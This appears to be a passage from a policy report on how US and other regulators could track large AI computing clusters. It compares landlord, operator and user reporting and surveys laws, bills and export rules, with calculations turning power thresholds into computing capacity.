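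Companies other than Anthropic could hold a detailed record of its computing at one TeraWulf site and only a rough record at another. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack is the intermediary between TeraWulf and Anthropic, and as the cluster's operator it may be able to see which machines Anthropic is using. At Hawesville, Anthropic has leased directly from TeraWulf and is paying for its own servers. TeraWulf will be able to measure power and cooling there, but probably won't be able to tell which machines worked together on a job.

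A landlord's power readings could be valuable if someone installed a meter fast enough to record the repeating changes in power use during training. TeraWulf would be a better host for such a meter than Anthropic, because TeraWulf owns the electrical equipment and doesn't train models. The advantage of using the landlord is small at Hyperion, because Meta will manage the property itself. An official who wanted independent readings there would have to place the meter where the utility's power lines reach the campus.

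### Putting the duty on whoever controls the chips

The simplest fix would be to name one company that always has to report. It could be the company that controls the accelerators, meaning the one that can grant and revoke users' access to them. That would be Oracle in Abilene, xAI at Colossus, Meta at Hyperion and probably Fluidstack in its part of Lake Mariner. Valor, TeraWulf and Blue Owl would then not have to work out whether they had acquired or possessed a cluster.

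The rule needs to define "control". A landlord can switch off a cluster's power, and OpenAI decides which jobs run on Oracle's chips, so both could be said to control the chips. A better test is who manages access, because that company also has the chip counts and the list of users. When a contractor manages access for a client, the rule could make them jointly responsible and let either file the report.

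For machines inside the United States, BIS would also need to stop limiting the reporting requirement to US persons, so that Core42's legal form wouldn't matter. For machines abroad, it could require an American developer to report any cluster where it rents more than the threshold capacity. Demanding answers from the foreign owner would be much harder, though the developer may not know exactly how the owner has connected the machines.

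### Naming the main users

If a report from Oracle didn't mention OpenAI, an official would go to the wrong company first. BIS could fix this by requiring each report to name the cluster's main users. A convenient cutoff would be access to at least 10^20 OP/s. Even if all of Google's 110,000 GPUs at Colossus were H100s, they would total about 1.1 × 10^20 OP/s at 16-bit precision, so the report would have to name Google.

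A smaller customer might not reach the reporting cutoff. Reflection's $150 million a month would rent about 18,000 GPUs at the price per chip that Google pays. If its GB300s are rated like the other chips at Colossus 2, they would total about 9 × 10^19 OP/s at 8-bit precision, just short of the cutoff. BIS might want a lower cutoff because Reflection builds openly available models, which outsiders can download and modify. But a very low one would also cover customers who only serve finished models or run experiments.

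Companies would object that this exposes their customers, though that objection is weaker for a confidential government report than for a public list. Classified users would need separate treatment. For example, SpaceX could report how much capacity the military uses without describing the work.

An official who knows which company uses a cluster can question that company and compare its answer with the operator's records, which is the main advantage of having two companies involved. The user's name alone doesn't show what the company trained.

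### Matching reports by site

BIS would also need a way to tell when two reports describe the same machines. Each report could give the address and building, the number and type of chips, the legal owner, the cluster operator and the main users. If xAI reported 440,000 chips and Valor reported 100,000 that it leased to xAI in the same building, an official could see that the total was 440,000 rather than 540,000. Officials could settle doubtful cases by comparing serial numbers.

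The definition of a site would affect the totals. Epoch AI groups buildings within about 10 kilometers of each other only if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator. Microsoft's new buildings in Abilene would be separate from Oracle's if grouped by hardware owner, but all ten buildings could count as one data center if grouped by facility operator, provided Crusoe runs them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) describes a second Stargate campus going up 20 kilometers away with a different developer, Vantage, but again with Oracle's chips and OpenAI as the user. If a fast cable connects the two campuses, 10 kilometers is a poor cutoff for deciding which buildings to count together.

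Separate fields for the owner, operator and user would let officials add up capacity in different ways for different questions. They could total OpenAI's access across Oracle's sites to see how large a training run OpenAI could attempt, and total the machines in each building to decide where to inspect.

Landlords could help with little effort by sending BIS the name of each large tenant and the power available to it. They wouldn't have to count chips or know anything about AI. If TeraWulf listed a tenant with 58 megawatts and no one had reported a cluster in those buildings, BIS could start by asking that tenant. But a landlord can only name the company on the lease, and that company may be renting the machines to somebody else.

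## Other disclosure rules for data centers and chips

No American rule now in force replaces the former duty to report large computing clusters. Several laws, bills and regulations would still give the government part of the same information, usually for other purposes, such as protecting households from higher electricity costs or keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies.

### California's definition of a cluster

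California came closest to writing the order's definition into state law. Its legislature passed *SB 1047*, a bill on the safety of very large AI models, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. His objection that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models had little to do with its provisions on clusters.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, includes the definition of a computing cluster. The definition uses the order's thresholds of over 100 gigabits per second for networking and at least 10^20 operations per second for capacity, and like the order it doesn't specify the precision of the arithmetic. But it omits the condition that the machines be in a single data center, so neighboring buildings joined by a fast enough cable could have counted as one cluster.

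The bill used the definition to require a cluster's operator to check on any customer renting enough computing to train a model the bill covered, which in its later versions meant more than 10^26 operations and a cost of over $100 million. It didn't require anyone to tell the state that a cluster existed. The operator had to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it meant to train such a model. It also had to log the internet addresses the customer connected from, and give its records to the state attorney general on request. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that operators would also have needed a way to shut down any machines a customer was using to train an advanced model.

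These records would have been much closer to job-level records than a capacity report is. However, the bill provided no list of operators, so the attorney general would have had to know which one to ask.

The operator's duties also applied only when there was a customer. A developer training on its own chips has no customer, so these duties would have missed the developers that the order's cluster duty was best suited to finding. At a site like Colossus, the operator would have kept records of Anthropic's use of the machines but not of the training of Grok. The bill's separate duties for developers would have applied to Grok, but the developer itself would have supplied the information. Heim and colleagues' proposal to treat a company's own model teams as customers would have filled this gap.

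### Three newer measures that leave clusters out

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the 2026 federal order on advanced AI all concern models. None of them requires a company to disclose a cluster's existence, location or capacity.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the largest developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law has no provisions on private clusters. It mentions only CalCompute, a cluster that the state would plan itself. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described CalCompute as a public cluster to support AI research and safety testing.

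New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It has much the same structure, requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

At the federal level, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Officials are to decide which models the order covers by testing how well the models can carry out cyberattacks, not by measuring the developer's computing power. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the tasks the order gives to federal agencies, and none of them involves counting chips or clusters.

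A presidential memorandum issued three days later comes slightly closer to cluster reporting. It directs defense and intelligence officials to work with industry on data center security. The Congressional Research Service says this work could include sharing information and joint testing. Officials may well learn where some large clusters are and how their owners protect them, but a company that declined to take part wouldn't have to tell them anything.

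### Reporting electricity and water

Rules on electricity use apply to a data center no matter who uses it, so a developer that trains on its own chips has to report too. The most developed scheme is the EU's. The Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 implementing regulation require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report to a European database every year. The first reports were due in September 2024. Operators report the owner's name, the location, the installed power, the energy and water used over the year, and whether the site is for one company's own use or for colocation. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

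Every European cluster near the order's threshold should be in that database, since 500 kilowatts would run only a few hundred H100s. The regulation also requires a measure of server capacity, but it uses a benchmark for ordinary processors that is of little use for GPUs. The EU publishes totals but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential.

The obvious U.S. agency for such a survey is the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency. In early 2024 it used an emergency procedure that skipped the usual public comments to start a similar survey, ordering bitcoin miners to report their electricity use. Miners sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

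A new bill in Congress would explicitly require the EIA to publish information about existing and proposed data centers. Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced the Data Center Oversight Act, H.R. 10950, on October 29, 2026. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) reports that operators would have to disclose who owns each data center, how much energy and water it uses, and which costs of supplying it could be passed on to other customers. They would also have to say whether the site is within 1,000 feet of a home, school, hospital or national park.

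A company could pay up to $1 million a day for failing to report or for filing an incomplete or misleading report, compared with a maximum fine of $10,000 under the Defense Production Act.

Ownership is the most useful item on Vindman's list for anyone interested in AI training, but also the easiest to misread. If "ownership" in the law refers to the building, the entry for Lake Mariner would name TeraWulf and could omit Fluidstack and Anthropic.

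The second bill is specifically about AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes H.R. 9183, which Representative Don Beyer introduced in June with Barragán as co-sponsor. It covers any facility, or connected group of facilities, that houses equipment for training or running AI and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 megawatts (MW). Operators would report their environmental impacts every year to the Environmental Protection Agency, which would post the reports without confidential business information. An operator that was six months late could face a penalty, though the bill doesn't set an amount. A 2024 version would have made the reporting voluntary.

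The words "connected group" would stop an owner from splitting one large site into several small ones on paper. But a report on environmental impacts needn't mention chips, and an operator could argue that its chip count is confidential business information.

Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Broadband Breakfast points out that Democrats will then control the House, which makes hearings on mandatory reporting more likely, though the Senate and the President would still have to agree to any bill.

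Grid regulators may get information sooner. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes technical standards for the power grid, has drafted some for large computing loads, and they passed their final ballot in October 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). Once the corporation's board and federal regulators approve them, they would cover loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). Such standards are meant to prevent blackouts, so the data regulators receive will probably describe how a site draws power and responds to grid disturbances. A site that generates all its own electricity, as Colossus 2 does, would apparently not be covered.

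### From megawatts to operations per second

The South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) gives 100 MW as roughly enough for 80,000 American households, so the 50 MW threshold in Beyer's bill corresponds to about 40,000. To compare this threshold with the one for clusters, an official needs to know how much power a site uses per accelerator, including the accelerator's share of the power for processors, network equipment and cooling.

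For H100s, the first Colossus site provides a figure. Pilz and colleagues put it at 200,000 chips and about 300 MW in March 2025, which is 1.5 kilowatts per chip. (Some of the chips were H200s, which do arithmetic at the same speed.) A 50 MW site could therefore power about 33,300 of them:

50,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.5 kilowatts per chip ≈ 33,300 chips

33,300 × 9.89 × 10^14 OP/s ≈ 3.3 × 10^19 OP/s

That is a third of the cluster threshold at the 16-bit rating and about two thirds at the 8-bit rating. An H100 cluster at the threshold needs about 152 MW at the 16-bit rating or 76 MW at the 8-bit rating. In the H100 generation, Beyer's bill would therefore have covered every reportable cluster and many smaller ones.

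The newer chips at Colossus 2 change the result. Epoch AI estimates that 440,000 GPUs there need 946 MW, or 2.15 kilowatts each, for the computing equipment alone. If cooling and electrical losses add a fifth, which is a high assumption for an efficient new site, each GPU needs about 2.6 kilowatts.

| Chips in a 50 MW site | Number of chips | Share of cluster threshold, 16-bit | Share of cluster threshold, 8-bit |
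|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 1.5 kW each | 33,300 | 33% | 66% |
| GB200 or GB300, 2.6 kW each with cooling | 19,400 | 48% | 97% |
| GB200 or GB300, 2.15 kW each without cooling | 23,300 | 58% | 116% |

By coincidence, a cluster at the 8-bit threshold now needs almost exactly 50 MW, the bill's cutoff. Such a cluster could fall above or below the cutoff depending on whether "rated capacity" includes cooling.

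The bill would start to miss reportable clusters once companies build them with Nvidia's Rubin chips. At the 8-bit rating, about 5,700 Rubin chips reach 10^20 OP/s. A cluster of that size would need 50 MW only if each chip accounted for almost 9 kilowatts, more than three times as much as a GPU at Colossus 2. Rubin chips very probably use less, so a company could build a cluster over the computing threshold without having to file an environmental report. At the 16-bit rating, reaching the threshold takes 25,000 chips, which would need 50 MW at only 2 kilowatts each, so the bill would probably still cover such a cluster.

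Each generation of chips does more arithmetic with the same electricity, particularly at low precision, so a fixed number of megawatts allows more computing every few years. A fixed megawatt threshold makes sense for a law about the grid, since a megawatt puts the same load on a power line whatever the chips do with it. In a law meant to find powerful clusters, Congress would have to keep lowering the threshold.

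Power figures also can't distinguish AI chips from other machines. A 50 MW hall of bitcoin miners or ordinary web servers has almost no capacity for AI training. Beyer's bill deals with this by covering only sites with AI equipment, but such a site might have 5 MW of GPUs and 45 MW of other equipment.

Annual energy use does indicate a site's average load, which a capacity report leaves out. A site that drew 50 MW all year would use 438,000 megawatt-hours. If its operator reported 300,000, its average load was about 34 MW, and the machines were evidently busy for much of the year. An official could then reject a claim that the cluster had mostly stood idle. But the official couldn't tell from the figure whether the machines were training a model or answering users, and it would arrive months after the work was done.

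### Asking overseas data centers about their users

A BIS export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires data centers to find out who is using their chips. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The new rule closes the gap this left, which meant that a Chinese company that could not legally buy advanced American chips could rent them in a third country.

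The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to ship advanced AI chips to a data center abroad if the shipper knows the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The data center must investigate its customers, including their indirect ownership. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media.

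The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the cutoff as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's usual measure for chips (the rating in trillions of OP/s multiplied by the number of bits). An H100 scores 15,832 at 8-bit precision, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Together these have a capacity of 1.5 × 10^18 OP/s at the 8-bit rating, which is 1/67 of the cluster threshold. They would use little more than 1 MW. With Rubin chips, 86 are enough.

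Suppose a data center in Norway rents 1,000 H100s to a company registered in Singapore. The data center has to find out where the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. If the headquarters is in Shanghai, the rental is over the cutoff and needs a license, but if it is in Oslo, the rental doesn't need one.

This rule is tighter than BIS's 2024 proposal on clusters in several respects. It adds together "linked data centers" that share work as a unified whole, even over digital links, so a company can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. It also applies when a data center takes on a Chinese customer long after the chips arrived. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer then needs the license, even if, as Morrison Foerster notes, the company holding the chips wasn't party to the original sale. Data centers that were already serving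 such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

The rule gives the government much less information than it gives the data centers. BIS sees a customer's details when someone applies for a license or when it investigates. A data center that checks its customers and finds no link to an embargoed country can continue serving them without reporting to BIS. There is no general register of overseas clusters or their users.

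The rule adds a license requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. Those reports should give BIS a partial record of the chips American companies have in the five countries. No other rule described here gives BIS anything closer to a capacity report.

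The rule doesn't cover clusters inside the United States, because buying and using chips there involves no export. It also doesn't apply when an American developer trains models on its own machines in Norway, since the developer is the user and is headquartered in the United States. The rule is meant to keep particular companies from using the chips, so it doesn't require anyone else to report what they are training.

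### The closest substitute

The table sets these measures beside the rescinded duty.

| Measure | Who discloses | Trigger | What they disclose | To whom | In force, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, cluster duty | Holders of clusters | 10^20 OP/s on a fast network | Existence, location, capacity | Commerce Department | No, rescinded |
| SB 1047, cluster provisions | Cluster operators | A customer able to train a covered model | The customer's identity and purpose | Attorney general, on request | No, vetoed |
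| SB 53 | Model developers | 10^26 operations | Safety plans, incidents | The public and the state | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Large model developers | 10^26 operations | Safety plans, incidents | The public and the state | No, starts January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | A model's cyber abilities | Early access to the model | Federal agencies | Yes |
| EU energy scheme | Data center operators | 500 kW of computing equipment | Owner, location, energy, water | EU database | Yes |
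| Data Center Oversight Act | Data center operators | Running a data center | Owner, energy, water, costs | EIA, then the public | No, a bill |
| H.R. 9183 | Operators of AI sites | 50 MW | Environmental impacts | EPA, then the public | No, a bill |
| BIS export rule | Overseas data centers, chip exporters | 12 million units for customers tied to embargoed countries | The customer's ownership | BIS, in license applications | Yes |

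The best combination would require three measures to pass. Under the Data Center Oversight Act, the government would learn that a site exists, who owns it and how much electricity it uses. The Act would also cover proposed sites, as the quarterly notices in BIS's 2024 proposal would have. H.R. 9183 would show which of the large sites house AI equipment. National customer checks like those in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would identify the companies renting the machines.

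Even together, these disclosure rules would leave out a cluster's computing capacity, which is the main fact in a capacity report. Officials would have to estimate it from electricity use, but 50 MW supports about 50% more computing with the GPUs at Colossus 2 than with H100s. They also wouldn't know which machines are connected by a fast network, so they couldn't tell one large cluster from several separate ones in the same building.

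Congress could fill both gaps cheaply by adding two questions to the EIA's survey: how many accelerators of each type are at the site, and which of them share a fast network. The agency could keep those answers confidential and publish the rest. Adding the questions would restore most of the rescinded reporting duty under a statute written for the purpose, so officials would not have to argue over how far the Defense Production Act reaches.

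Developers training on their own chips would still be the hardest to check. The survey would show what they own, but customer checks don't apply when there is no outside customer, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on what the developer says about its models.
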